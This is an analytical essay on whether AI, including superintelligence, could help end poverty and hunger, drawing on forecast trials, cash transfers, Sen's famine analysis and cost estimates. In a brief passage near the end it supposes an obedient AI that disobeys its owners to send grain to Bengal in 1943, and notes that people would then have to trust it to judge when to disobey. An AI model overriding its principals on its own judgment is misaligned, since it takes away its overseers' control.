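Farmers in Telangana, a state in southern India, have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* that a three-week delay has typically cut rice yields by 2.7 to 4.5 percent and cotton yields by 6.9 to 11.5 percent. Their 2022 trial covered 250 villages, with about five farmers in each. They gave farmers in 100 villages a forecast of when the rains would start, about 40 days ahead, offered insurance to farmers in 50 others, and gave neither to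 farmers in the remaining 100.

The forecast correctly predicted that the monsoon would start at about the usual time. Farmers who had expected earlier rain cut the area they planted by 22 percent, and those who had expected later rain increased it by 21 percent, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. Farmers who had already expected the right date changed little. On average, farmers with the forecast consumed 7 percent more food per person than the comparison group, whose food consumption was worth $13.22 per person per month, so the gain was worth about 93 cents.

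This is a good return on information that costs very little to send. But the effects on food and overall welfare were only just statistically significant, and floods in July made it hard to tell what happened to profits.

The World Bank presents this forecast as AI and says it saved some farmers as much as $560 each. Both claims are probably too generous. Burlig and colleagues describe the forecast simply as the work of the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, based on a method published in 2016. Their estimates of profit gains are also very uncertain. The trial is better evidence that accurate forecasts help farmers than that AI helps them.

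In 2025, the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers. The forecasts came up to four weeks before the rain, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. The system combined AI weather models with a statistical model of what farmers would expect from past years, and the combination was more accurate than either part alone. Researchers had first tested the AI models on monsoons outside their training data, as *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains. The 2025 forecasts correctly predicted an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance, during which seeds planted too early could have died.

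The government then planned to add its own scientists' weather models to the system for the 2026 summer crop, according to Agri Times. The programme shows that AI can produce useful forecasts and that a government can send them to tens of millions of people, but not how much those people gained. The Telangana trial suggests the gain could be worthwhile. However, farmers in the trial heard the forecast in person from people working with a respected research institute, and farmers who get a text message may be less likely to trust it.

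AI can also help farmers after they have planted. Nuru, a phone app that works without an internet connection, diagnosed diseased cassava leaves more accurately than government farm advisers did. A correct diagnosis helps little, though, unless the farmer can then get healthy plants or treat the disease.

### Choosing who gets cash

Governments have also used AI to decide which households should get cash transfers. The method relies on differences in how poor and rich people use their phones, such as how often they call and how much credit they buy. Researchers first survey a few thousand households to find out which are poor, then train a program to recognise poor households' patterns of phone use in everyone else's records.

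In 2020, Togo's government used phone records and satellite images to choose who would receive emergency cash during the pandemic. This method missed fewer poor people than choosing by area alone would have. A full register of households would have worked better, but Togo didn't have one, and the pandemic made it hard to send staff from door to door. The method was less successful in Bangladesh, where it identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods of choosing recipients, according to the World Bank.

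The two results are compatible, because the value of phone data depends on what a government would use instead. Replacing good household surveys with phone data could leave more poor people without help, but if a government has no list of poor people, even a rough one based on phone data might allow payments to start within weeks. People without phones are the hardest to find this way, and many of them are among the poorest.

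### Who uses AI

These benefits depend on access, and people in poor countries use AI far less than people in rich ones. The World Bank estimates that by April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had used ChatGPT, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries had. Middle-income countries were in between, at 4.7 percent for the poorer half of the group and 5.8 percent for the richer half. These estimates come from website traffic, which undercounts users in China and may overcount people in rich countries who own several devices. But they also leave out everyone who is offline, so the gap among all people is probably wider.

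Differences in the types of work people do explain only part of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although jobs in high-income countries were only about three times as exposed to AI.

More than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries, which makes the gap look smaller. But most of the world's people live in these countries, so they can have more users even if a much smaller share of their people use AI. Many of these users are in middle-income countries such as India and Brazil, not in the poorest ones.

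Businesses show a similar pattern. In a 2026 survey, 20 percent of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. For more advanced uses, such as automating a series of tasks, the figures were 10 and 24 percent. The survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers, and none of the six developing countries is low-income. In poorer countries more than half of workers are self-employed, so we can learn little from the survey about whether people such as roadside vegetable sellers use AI.

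### The World Bank's case for AI

The World Bank nevertheless argues that AI could help developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, mainly by making up for shortages of doctors, teachers and other experts. It also expects AI to replace fewer workers there than in rich countries. The table gives the estimates in the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), and the last column shows the jobs left over.

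| Countries | Jobs at risk of automation | Jobs open to a productivity boost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income | 4.5 percent | 16.2 percent | 79.3 percent |
| High-income | 14.2 percent | 18.7 percent | 67.1 percent |

(The foreword to the full report puts the share at risk in rich countries at more than a third, which does not match the figure in the report's own overview.)

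Researchers produce estimates like these by dividing each occupation into tasks and judging how well generative AI could do each one. A call-centre worker mostly answers questions, so AI could do much of the job. A nurse might use AI to interpret a scan but would still have to treat the patient. AI could do almost none of the work of a farmer who weeds by hand, so farming counts as "neither". The farmer could still benefit from a better forecast, so the last column includes many people whom AI might help in other ways. The estimates also describe jobs and generative AI as they are now. Capable and cheap robots would put many more manual jobs at risk.

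So far, AI seems to have replaced few workers in poorer countries. After ChatGPT's release, online advertisements for the jobs it could most easily do fell clearly in high-income countries, but the average fall elsewhere was too small to distinguish from chance. In South Asia, though, monthly advertisements for the office jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 20 percent. Few of these jobs go to extremely poor people, but they are among the better jobs an educated child from a poor family might hope to get.

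Although only a small share of jobs is at risk, the losses could come before the gains, according to a study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Office workers whose jobs AI could replace usually have internet access already, so their employers can adopt AI quickly, while workers whom AI could make more productive often have no reliable connection.

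The World Bank forecasts that AI will raise growth more in rich countries than in poor ones. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing economies, and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced ones. Potential growth is how fast an economy can grow when it makes full use of its workers and equipment. The method behind the forecasts multiplies the productivity gain on each task by that task's share of the economy. If AI made workers 20 percent more productive at tasks that account for 5 percent of output, total productivity would rise by about 1 percent. Poorer countries gain less because fewer of their tasks suit AI and fewer of their firms use it.

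Even the smaller increase could matter a great deal to someone in extreme poverty. If growth per person rose from 2 to 2.8 percent a year and poor people shared in it equally, someone living on $1.95 a day would reach $3.00 in about 16 years instead of 22. But this is the Bank's best case, and the extra growth would come largely from offices and other businesses that employ few of the poorest people.

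The World Bank's optimism depends on countries having power, internet connections, skills and competent institutions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools had no regular electricity in 2024 and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. About 89 percent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. AI tutors might help with reading, and voice calls can reach people who can't read at all. But a government should probably bring electricity to a school before buying AI tutors for it. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

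Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. He wants them to adapt small, cheap tools to local conditions. This is plausible for a task such as diagnosing a crop disease, which a small program can do on a phone. But Rori, which students can reach with a basic phone, uses a large model in a distant data centre. Developers also usually make small models by adapting larger ones. Gill's point is that poor countries don't have to build the largest systems themselves, but many of the tools he recommends still depend on companies elsewhere building them.

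### What the trials suggest about stronger AI

The Kenyan and Nigerian trials used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their results are a poor guide to what a chatbot could do now, let alone a superintelligence. A better chatbot might request a shop's accounts and advise against price cuts the shop couldn't afford. The owners who lost money in 2023 might have gained from such advice. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating the trial with a newer model.

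Stronger AI can also quickly become cheaper to run, as smaller models match larger ones. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024 a model with 3.8 billion, small enough to run on a phone, could match it. Within a few years, poor people with a suitable phone and a way to charge it might therefore get abilities that now require a data centre.

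But better advice has limits. The Telangana forecast correctly predicted the start of the monsoon 40 days ahead, and even a superintelligence could hardly have done much better. The forecast raised food consumption by 7 percent, but the farmers still had the same land, seeds and savings, and no protection from the floods. A superintelligence could answer many other questions too, and the gains might add up. Still, advice alone would probably leave many of these families poor.

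The larger hopes for superintelligence depend on inventions such as new vaccines and crops, which trials of existing AI systems don't test. The modest results and the successful trials are therefore equally weak evidence about whether Amodei's predictions about medicine are right.

A trial also can't show what happens when everyone has the technology. If AI helps one shop win customers, some of those customers may come from the shop next door. If a good forecast leads every cotton farmer in India to plant more, the price of cotton could fall, which would offset part of the farmers' gain but benefit people who buy clothes. Wages are an even bigger gap in the evidence. A trial that gives an AI assistant to a few hundred workers can measure how much more they produce, but it can't show what employers would pay them once AI could do the whole job.

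## Whether ending poverty and hunger needs superintelligence

Critics of the AI companies' promises argue that the world doesn't need superintelligence to end poverty or hunger, because people already know how to grow enough food and get money to poor households. They say the world lacks funding, peace and governments that want to help, and that greater intelligence would supply none of these.

This argument can support the conclusion that people could end poverty without superintelligence, if the known methods work and someone can afford them. It is harder to show that superintelligence wouldn't help much, because that also requires showing that it couldn't fix a lack of money, peace or goodwill.

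### Critics of the promise

Few critics make the whole argument, and most of them focus mainly on something other than poverty. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, comes closest. It quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that "world hunger and poverty will be solved". The chapter replies that solving such problems is hard partly because it requires changing the behavior of many people who usually follow their own short-term interests. A superintelligence would need to find a solution that is effective, affordable, morally acceptable to everyone, and possible to carry out in time, and such a solution may not exist.

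This is more pessimistic than the claim that people already know what to do. If poverty has no acceptable solution, people can't end it without superintelligence either. The chapter also expresses doubt that anyone will build a useful superintelligence soon, but its evidence is about models from 2024 or earlier, which were far weaker than today's.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a similar point about climate change. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has suggested that people aren't set up to cooperate on the climate, so the best hope is to build data centres and let advanced AI solve the problem. The institute answers that this hides the need for political will, international cooperation and money. It adds that past promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how the fixes would work. That complaint applies more to Musk's remarks about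 poverty than to Amodei's essay, which describes how AI might help.

Linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the research director of an AI institute, object to the idea of superintelligence itself. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an excerpt from their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that "general intelligence" has no accepted definition and that talk of superintelligence mostly helps companies sell products and attract investors. If they are right, the promise that superintelligence will end poverty is too vague to test. But an AI system could still help breed a better cassava plant, whether or not it counted as superintelligent.

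### Starving where there is food

*Poverty and Famines* (1981), by the economist Amartya Sen, provides the best evidence that hunger isn't simply a lack of food. It defines starvation as "some people not having enough food to eat", which can happen even when there is enough food for everyone. Sen used the word "entitlement" for everything a person can legally get by using or trading what they own. A farmer can eat her own rice, but a labourer who owns little except his ability to work has to earn wages to buy it. If he loses his job, or if the price of rice rises much faster than his pay, he can starve even when there is plenty of food nearby.

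Sen's main example was the famine of 1943 in Bengal, then a province of British India. Estimates of the death toll range from 800,000 to 3.8 million. The official inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. But Sen calculated from the inquiry's figures that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. When he included wheat and allowed for population growth, he found about 9 percent more grain per person than in 1941.

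The amount of rice a labourer could buy had fallen much further. The table uses wages and prices that Sen took from local records in Birbhum, a district in western Bengal. A seer is about 0.93 kilograms.

| Month | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of rice (rupees per seer) | Rice bought by a day's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.5 kg |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.9 kg |
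| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.6 kg |
| January 1944 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 1.6 kg |

By May 1943, wages were 35 percent higher than in December 1941, but rice cost more than five times as much. A day's pay bought roughly enough rice for one adult, with nothing left for children or for days without work. Barbers did even worse, and that summer had to give more than five haircuts to buy the rice that one haircut had bought before.

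People who grew rice were much safer. In a survey of 386 villages, 1.3 percent of families who farmed their own land or a share of someone else's became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6 percent of farm labourers' families and 9.6 percent of fishing families. Many fishermen had lost their livelihoods because the government had removed larger boats from the rivers in case Japanese forces invaded and used them.

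Sen traced the rise in prices mainly to the war. The government printed money to pay for military construction, which increased demand for rice, and it arranged food supplies for more than a million workers in Calcutta and their families. In his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, he called this a "boom famine". City workers had more money to spend on food, while rural labourers faced higher prices without a matching rise in pay. Economic growth can therefore make some people hungrier if it raises food prices faster than their pay.

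Historians still disagree about the harvest. Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) argues in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* that Bengal really was short of rice. A cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged the crop of late 1942, and even a normal crop provided only about a pound of rice per person per day. The authorities blamed hoarders, but in August 1943 officers searched 250,000 homes and businesses in and around Calcutta and found few large stocks.

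Even so, Ó Gráda mainly blames a "lack of political will". One merchant put the shortage at a million tons, which Ó Gráda thinks Bengal might have coped with in peacetime. In July 1943 Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, asked the war cabinet for help. Ministers offered no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley, and in September they refused to divert ships to carry more before the next harvest.

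The two accounts imply different remedies. To buy as much rice in May 1943 as in December 1941, a labourer in Birbhum needed about 2.06 rupees a day, four times the actual wage. If Sen is right about the harvest, giving labourers money would have let them buy a fair share of the rice that existed. If Ó Gráda is right, much of that money would have pushed prices up further, and Bengal also needed imported grain. But a government in 1943 knew how to carry out either remedy.

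The 1974 famine in Bangladesh is a clearer case of starvation without a fall in the food supply. Sen found that the country had more food per person that year than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. In Rangpur, the district where the largest share of people sought famine relief, rice production had risen by 17 percent. But floods had reduced farm work, and by October a day's wage bought 45 percent less rice than a year earlier. Akhtar Hossain agrees that a sudden fall in the food supply didn't cause the famine, and blames inflation that began with the government's economic policies in 1972.

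Foreign politics made the government's task harder. The United States threatened to cut off food aid unless Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba. Bangladesh gave in, but by the time American food shipments resumed, the famine was largely over.

Sen also argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, because newspapers report hunger and voters can remove a government that ignores it. Ó Gráda notes that Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess later found some support for this in India. State governments gave more generous disaster relief where more people read newspapers and politicians were more accountable to voters.

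### War and hunger today

Conflict is the main cause of the most severe hunger today. In November 2026, UN agencies warned that hunger would get much worse in 16 places over the next six months. The gravest threats were in Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen (Schoenthaler, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, 2026). The agencies' previous list, from June, had 13 places, and conflict affected 12 of them (Global Issues, *Worsening hunger could push millions closer to famine in 13 global hotspots*, 2026).

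In Sudan, 13 areas could fall into famine by the end of January 2027 if events go badly, according to Inquisitr's *UN food agencies warn hunger will worsen in 16 hotspots* (2026). In two camps for displaced people in South Darfur, malnutrition has already passed the level used to identify famine. Fighting drives farmers off their land and closes markets, and armed groups can block or steal food aid. A trader with grain fifty kilometres from a hungry town might have no safe way to deliver it.

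But war explains famine much better than it explains ordinary hunger. Many undernourished people in Asia live in countries at peace and can't afford enough food. Weather also contributes to hunger. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) describes new dangers in southern Africa and Central America from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean that changes rainfall around the world. Beth Bechdol, a deputy head of FAO, the UN's food agency, wants aid organisations to use El Niño forecasts to deliver seeds and protect livestock before a disaster. The forecasts already exist, but aid budgets are shrinking.

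### What happens when poor people get money

Cash transfers directly remedy the kind of hunger that Sen described, and most poor countries already have a programme that pays them. One worry is that a sudden influx of money into a village will raise prices and hurt neighbours who received nothing. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in western Kenya in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*.

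The charity GiveDirectly used mobile phones to send more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each, or about three quarters of what such a household spent in a year. Families qualified if they lived in a house with a thatched roof, as about a third did. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part. They also varied the share of villages taking part in each area, from one third to two thirds, to see how the money affected people nearby.

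Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they otherwise would have, about the same gain as the recipients. Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average. When a family bought flour or a new roof, the miller and the builder earned more and spent some of it locally. Each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

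Egger and colleagues think prices stayed almost level because many businesses had time to spare. The average business outside farming had only about two customers an hour, and a miller waiting for customers can grind more maize without buying another mill. In Bengal, by contrast, extra spending raised the price of rice because sellers couldn't easily get more. Money helps most when there is more food to buy or someone can bring it in.

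The result is strong evidence about one region of Kenya but may not hold everywhere. The money came from foreign donors. If the government had raised it by taxing other Kenyans, those taxpayers would have had less to spend, and the overall gain would have been smaller. The transfers were also less than 0.1 percent of Kenya's economy, so a national programme might raise prices more. The area was peaceful, the economy was growing, and people already used mobile money. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, although the random choice of villages made it harder for this to affect the results.

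The study also doesn't show that a single payment ends poverty. Adjusted for purchasing power, the grant was worth $1,871. A family of four living on $2.00 a day each is $1,460 a year short of the extreme poverty line. The grant could cover that gap for about fifteen months, ignoring changes in prices since the study. If the family instead invested the whole grant at a return of 20 percent a year, each person would gain about 26 cents a day and still be extremely poor. Most families in this position would need further payments until they could earn more.

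Transfers have a weakness in that donors can stop paying, but this doesn't make superintelligence necessary. Rich countries depend on permanent transfers too. Sen argued that Britain and the United States avoid famine because people who lose their jobs can claim benefits, not because the average person is rich. A world fund for the poorest would apply the same idea across borders. Whether it would work is a separate question from what it would cost and who could pay.

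### Whether tool AI would be enough

Some useful knowledge is still missing, such as how to breed crops that resist new diseases. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, argues that people can get most of this knowledge with tool AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but can do nothing else. A small chatbot can discuss almost anything but isn't very capable and does little on its own.

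Aguirre would let companies build systems with one of these properties fairly freely, but would put stricter controls on systems with two. Nobody could build a system strong in all three until people knew how to make it safe. Governments would enforce this partly by limiting how much computing power a company could use to train or run a model. Developers of dangerous systems would also have to pay for any harm they caused.

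In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, Aguirre says that by giving up superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He would give better tools to the millions of scientists who already exist instead of building Amodei's AI geniuses. He admits that curing diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he points out that people could still build more powerful AI later, whereas they might not be able to undo a disaster.

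Aguirre's main examples come from science and medicine, but the case for tool AI seems fairly strong for poverty. Most of the AI that researchers have tried in poor countries already fits his description. The forecasts sent to Indian farmers come from specialised weather models, and the tutor in Nigeria answered when a student asked. Tool AI also seems suited to breeding cassava, and superintelligence might not save much time there because the field trials would take years anyway.

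For some diseases the delay could matter more. If superintelligence could produce a very effective malaria vaccine ten years sooner, poor families in Africa would suffer most from waiting. But an AI that specialised in designing vaccines might be nearly as fast, and nobody knows how large the difference would be.

The limit of what counts as a tool is also hard to define. In March 2025, Aguirre thought tool AI would probably be manageable if it stayed about as capable as the best systems at the time. Models have since become more capable and can work alone for longer. A rule that allowed the most useful of today's systems might therefore allow some that he would consider dangerous.

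### What people still don't know

According to Ó Gráda, Amery claimed that nobody in Bengal recognised the effect of the rice disease until about April 1943, months after the harvest. A phone app that could diagnose diseased rice might have given the government more time to find grain, but this would have helped only if ministers had been willing to act on the information. Officials in Delhi had already warned London of a coming crisis in December 1942, and by March 1943 at least two officials were predicting famine.

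Poor administration is also partly a problem of knowledge. Better AI might find poor people whom Togo's phone-based method missed, but it would help much less where officials prefer to send the money to their own supporters.

The biggest gap in knowledge is about economic growth. Nobody has a reliable method for making a very poor country grow as South Korea did, and economists still argue about which of East Asia's policies worked. Transfers can go ahead before that argument is settled, but most poor countries would have to grow to end poverty without depending on payments from abroad. Superintelligence could be very valuable if it found a reliable method. Ordinary researchers might also find one, though they have been looking for a long time.

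### Whether intelligence could supply money and peace

Even if people could end poverty without superintelligence, they might not. For decades, the world has had enough food and money to do far more than it has. Supporters of superintelligence can therefore accept that it isn't necessary and still argue that it would make ending poverty much more likely. To answer this, critics would have to show either that political will is likely to improve without superintelligence or that superintelligence wouldn't help.

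Superintelligence could help by making people in rich countries rich enough to end poverty without becoming more generous. Suppose ending extreme poverty would cost each taxpayer in those countries $200 a year, but they are willing to pay only $50. If AI raised their incomes tenfold and they gave the same share, they would pay $500, which would be more than enough. This is probably the best reply to the claim that intelligence can't replace political will. But people don't always give more as they get richer. Aid budgets were shrinking in 2026 even though the world economy was still growing.

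AI might also help people to cooperate. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre describes coordination problems, in which nearly everyone would be better off if they all changed their behaviour, but anyone who went first would lose out. Some of the failure to help the poor is a coordination problem. If ten governments would each give $1 billion on condition that the others did too, AI could help them draft an agreement and check that everyone had paid. However, if most of them would rather keep the money whatever the others did, they would have no reason to make an agreement.

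The same is true of war. Two armies might both want a ceasefire, but each might fear that the other would use it to bring in weapons. AI that watched the roads by satellite could make each side more willing to stop fighting. The monitoring would achieve little if the commanders were getting rich by taxing food convoys, unless someone could pay them more to make peace or force them to.

A superintelligence might be able to do more than this. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes social skills far beyond those of any person. Such a system might negotiate extraordinarily well, so critics can't rule out that greater intelligence would bring peace. But a machine that could persuade a warlord to disarm could probably talk voters into almost anything, and few people would want a company or government to own it.

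### Whether an obedient AI would feed the hungry

Making a superintelligence obey its owners would solve one part of the alignment problem, but it wouldn't make the owners more generous. They would probably be companies or governments in rich countries. Rich countries could already pay to feed many more people, but they choose to spend most of their money on other things, and an obedient AI might make the same choice.

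This argument depends on why hunger continues. In Sudan, many donors want to help but can't reach people safely, so the hunger there isn't good evidence of what they would do with more power. The argument also looks weaker if superintelligence makes help very cheap, because someone who refuses to give $200 a year might happily tell an AI to feed a million people if it cost nothing.

Helping the poor would usually take land, energy or computing power that the owners might prefer to use for something else. In 1943 the British war cabinet knew that people in Bengal were starving and had ships that could have carried grain there, but it wanted the ships for the war. An obedient AI would have helped the ministers plan their military operations. If it had disobeyed them and sent grain instead, it might have saved a great many lives, but people would then have had to trust it to know when to disobey.

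## What ending poverty and hunger would cost, compared with spending on AI

According to the most detailed estimate so far, cash transfers costing $304 billion a year could cut extreme poverty to about 1 percent of the world's people. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together invest that much about every five months, mostly in data centres and chips. These figures are good evidence that the world could afford the transfers, but much weaker evidence that spending on AI comes at poor people's expense.

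### Estimating the cost of ending extreme poverty

If governments knew exactly how much each household consumed, they could give every poor household just enough to reach the poverty line. The total cost, called the poverty gap, would have been about 0.08 percent of world output in 2023, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026). But governments don't have this information. Household surveys typically cover between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and surveying everyone would cost too much. People would also have a reason to understate their consumption if their payments depended on it.

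The three households of four people in the earlier example consume $2.00, $2.50 and $6.00 per person a day. With a poverty line of $3.00, their combined poverty gap is $6.00 a day. A payer who can't tell the households apart has to give all twelve people $1.00 each to be sure of lifting everyone to the line, which costs $12.00 a day. If the payer can see that the richest household owns a car and excludes that household, the cost falls to $8.00. This is still a third more than the gap, because the second household gets twice what it needs.

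Sahoo and colleagues apply this reasoning to surveys from 34 countries, where 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people live. Their main results use the older poverty line of $2.15. Each survey records what households consume and traits that officials could check, such as where people live, how much schooling they have and whether they own a refrigerator. The researchers excluded income, which is hard to verify, and ethnicity, religion and caste, which would raise ethical and political objections. That left 40 to 420 traits, depending on the country.

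They then used 60 percent of the households in each survey to train a program that predicts how much consumption varies among households with the same traits. An average would not be enough, because each payment has to be large enough for nearly all the households that receive it. Suppose the aim is to leave at most 2 percent of each type of household in poverty:

- Among families with thatched roofs and no schooling, 2 percent consume less than $0.95 per person a day. Every such family gets $1.20 per person, the difference between $0.95 and $2.15.
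- Among families with tin roofs and a motorbike, 2 percent consume less than $2.05, so each gets $0.10 per person.
- Fewer than 2 percent of families with cars are poor to begin with, so they get nothing.

Most of the families with thatched roofs consumed more than $0.95, so they get more than they need. This is the main reason the programme costs more than the poverty gap.

Finally, the researchers applied the payments to the other 40 percent of households, which they had not used in training, and counted how many would still be poor. By trying different budgets, they found how much it would cost to leave only 1 percent of people below the line in every country.

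The program tries to shrink the poverty gap rather than the headcount rate, because the cheapest way to cut the headcount rate can be to neglect the poorest. Giving priority to the poorest did not make the 1 percent target more expensive to reach. When Sahoo and colleagues tried to minimise the headcount rate directly, they saved nothing, because the calculation required more detailed predictions than the surveys could support, which made the payments less accurate.

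### What the transfers would cost

Cutting the poverty rate in the 34 countries from 13 percent to 1 percent would cost $211 billion a year. That is 4.0 times the amount by which the poverty gap would fall, but 19 percent of the cost of a universal basic income that paid everyone $2.15 a day. The table compares ways of paying people in these countries. All but the basic income are designed to bring the poverty rate to 1 percent, and the amounts marked "about" are calculated from percentages in the study.

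| Who gets what | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Each poor household gets exactly what it needs (impossible in practice) | $52 billion |
| Payments vary with households' traits | $211 billion |
| Eligible households all get the same amount per person | about $293 billion |
| Payments vary only by region and between town and country | about $306 billion |
| Everyone in a country gets the same amount | about $370 billion |
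| Everyone gets $2.15 a day | about $1.1 trillion |

The simpler programmes have advantages that may be worth the extra money. A single fixed payment is easy to explain. Paying by region gives people less opportunity to cheat, since payments don't depend on home inspections. But small payments would not reduce the poverty rate very far, whatever the budget. Many existing programmes give about a fifth of what a poor person consumes, which would raise someone on $1.50 a day to only $1.80.

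Using ordinary machine learning to vary the payments saves about $159 billion a year compared with giving everyone in a country the same amount. This supports the view that tool AI could do much of what poor people need. Perfect knowledge of what every family consumes would save about $159 billion more, but getting it would require very close surveillance.

Identifying which households are poor matters least in the poorest countries, because when most people are poor, paying everyone costs little more than trying to pay only the poor. The cost of ending poverty ranges from 1.3 to 14.7 times the poverty gap. The multiple tends to be higher where poor people are a small minority, because they are harder to find.

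Sahoo and colleagues estimated the cost for the whole world at $304 billion a year, or 0.28 percent of world output in 2023, by assuming that other countries would follow the same pattern. That spending would still leave about 80 million people extremely poor. Finding them would be so difficult that ending extreme poverty completely would in effect require a universal basic income.

The newer $3.00 poverty line raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64 percent, to $347 billion. The study gives no global figure for this line, but if costs elsewhere rose by the same proportion, the total would be about $500 billion a year.

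Newspapers and campaigners often give different figures because they use an earlier version of the study. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) had surveys from only 23 countries, where half the world's poor live, and estimated a cost of $170 billion a year for those countries. Levitt (2026) reports in *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* that the corresponding global figure was $318 billion. The newer version's estimate for its sample is higher because the sample covers more people, but its global estimate is slightly lower.

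The estimate is probably most reliable for peaceful countries with recent surveys. Sudan's survey dates from 2009 and Yemen's from 2014, so neither reflects how war has since affected incomes. The sample leaves out Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan because the researchers could not find reliable exchange rates for them. Surveys also tend to miss refugees and internally displaced people. Paying all of these people $2.15 a day would raise the estimated cost from 0.28 percent of world output to at most 0.32 percent.

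Running the programme should be fairly cheap in most places. Governments have registered households for about $1 to $3 each, and payment companies typically charge up to 3 percent of the money they deliver. But these prices come from countries such as Brazil, Pakistan and the Philippines. Paying people in Darfur would cost far more and might not be possible.

### What ending hunger would cost

Estimates for hunger vary much more than those for poverty. A common figure, $93 billion a year on top of existing spending, comes from *Cost of Ending Hunger* (von Braun, Chichaibelu and colleagues, 2024). The paper ranks ten measures that could work by 2030, including school meals, emergency aid and social protection, by the cost of lifting one person out of hunger. It then adds up the costs, starting with the cheapest measure, until the plan covers about 700 million people.

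With this method, the cost per person rises as more people are helped. Lifting 500 million people out of hunger by 2030 would cost $27 billion a year, or $54 per person. Lifting the next 200 million would cost another $66 billion, or $330 per person.

Ending hunger would be cheaper with a later deadline. Helping 700 million people by 2040 would cost $21 billion a year, because irrigation and agricultural research would have time to raise harvests, but many people would go hungry for another ten years. A 2020 study put the cost of meeting the 2030 deadline at only $30 billion a year. In *Ending Hunger Remains the Goal*, von Braun (2026) blames the increase since then on delay.

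The $93 billion figure is now out of date. The plan assumed that extra spending would begin in 2025, but aid fell sharply that year. With less time left, helping each person would probably cost more. But the UN now expects 510 to 520 million undernourished people in 2030, rather than 700 million, which would lower the total.

The next table includes older estimates from FAO's *The cost of policies and interventions to end hunger and malnutrition*. All amounts are in addition to existing spending.

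| Goal | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Reduce undernourishment to 5 percent by 2030 | $11 billion |
| Lift 700 million people out of hunger by 2040 | $21 billion |
| Reduce undernourishment to 3 percent by 2030 | $33 billion |
| Lift 700 million people out of hunger by 2030 | $93 billion |
| End hunger by ending extreme poverty by 2030 | $265 billion |
| Reduce undernourishment to 5 percent and make healthy diets affordable for 568 million more people by 2030 | $1.4 trillion |

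*Modelling the additional investment needed to end hunger* (El Harty and Smaller, 2024) compared eight studies and concluded that their cost estimates differ largely because the researchers asked different questions. The $11 billion plan would leave about 310 million people undernourished. A target above zero is defensible, because FAO doesn't consider its estimates reliable when they fall below 2.5 percent of a country's population. But a politician told that "ending hunger" costs $11 billion a year probably wouldn't realise how many people would still be hungry.

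The studies also start from different forecasts of how many people would be hungry in 2030 without extra spending, ranging from 475 million in one study to 700 million in another. The $265 billion plan is based on the view, much like Sen's, that people go hungry because they lack money, and most of its budget goes to farming and other rural investment that would raise poor people's incomes. The most expensive plan is also meant to improve diets and limit environmental damage. Its cost is unclear, since FAO gives $1.4 trillion a year and El Harty and Smaller give $680 billion for what appears to be the same plan.

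I would trust these figures less than the estimates for poverty.

Sahoo and colleagues only have to assume that giving someone a dollar lets them spend a dollar more. The hunger estimates also depend on predicting, for example, how much teaching women to read would reduce hunger several years later. A separate FAO model put the cost of the 2030 goal at $90 billion a year, which supports the $93 billion estimate, but the two are not fully independent because two of the $93 billion study's four authors work at FAO.

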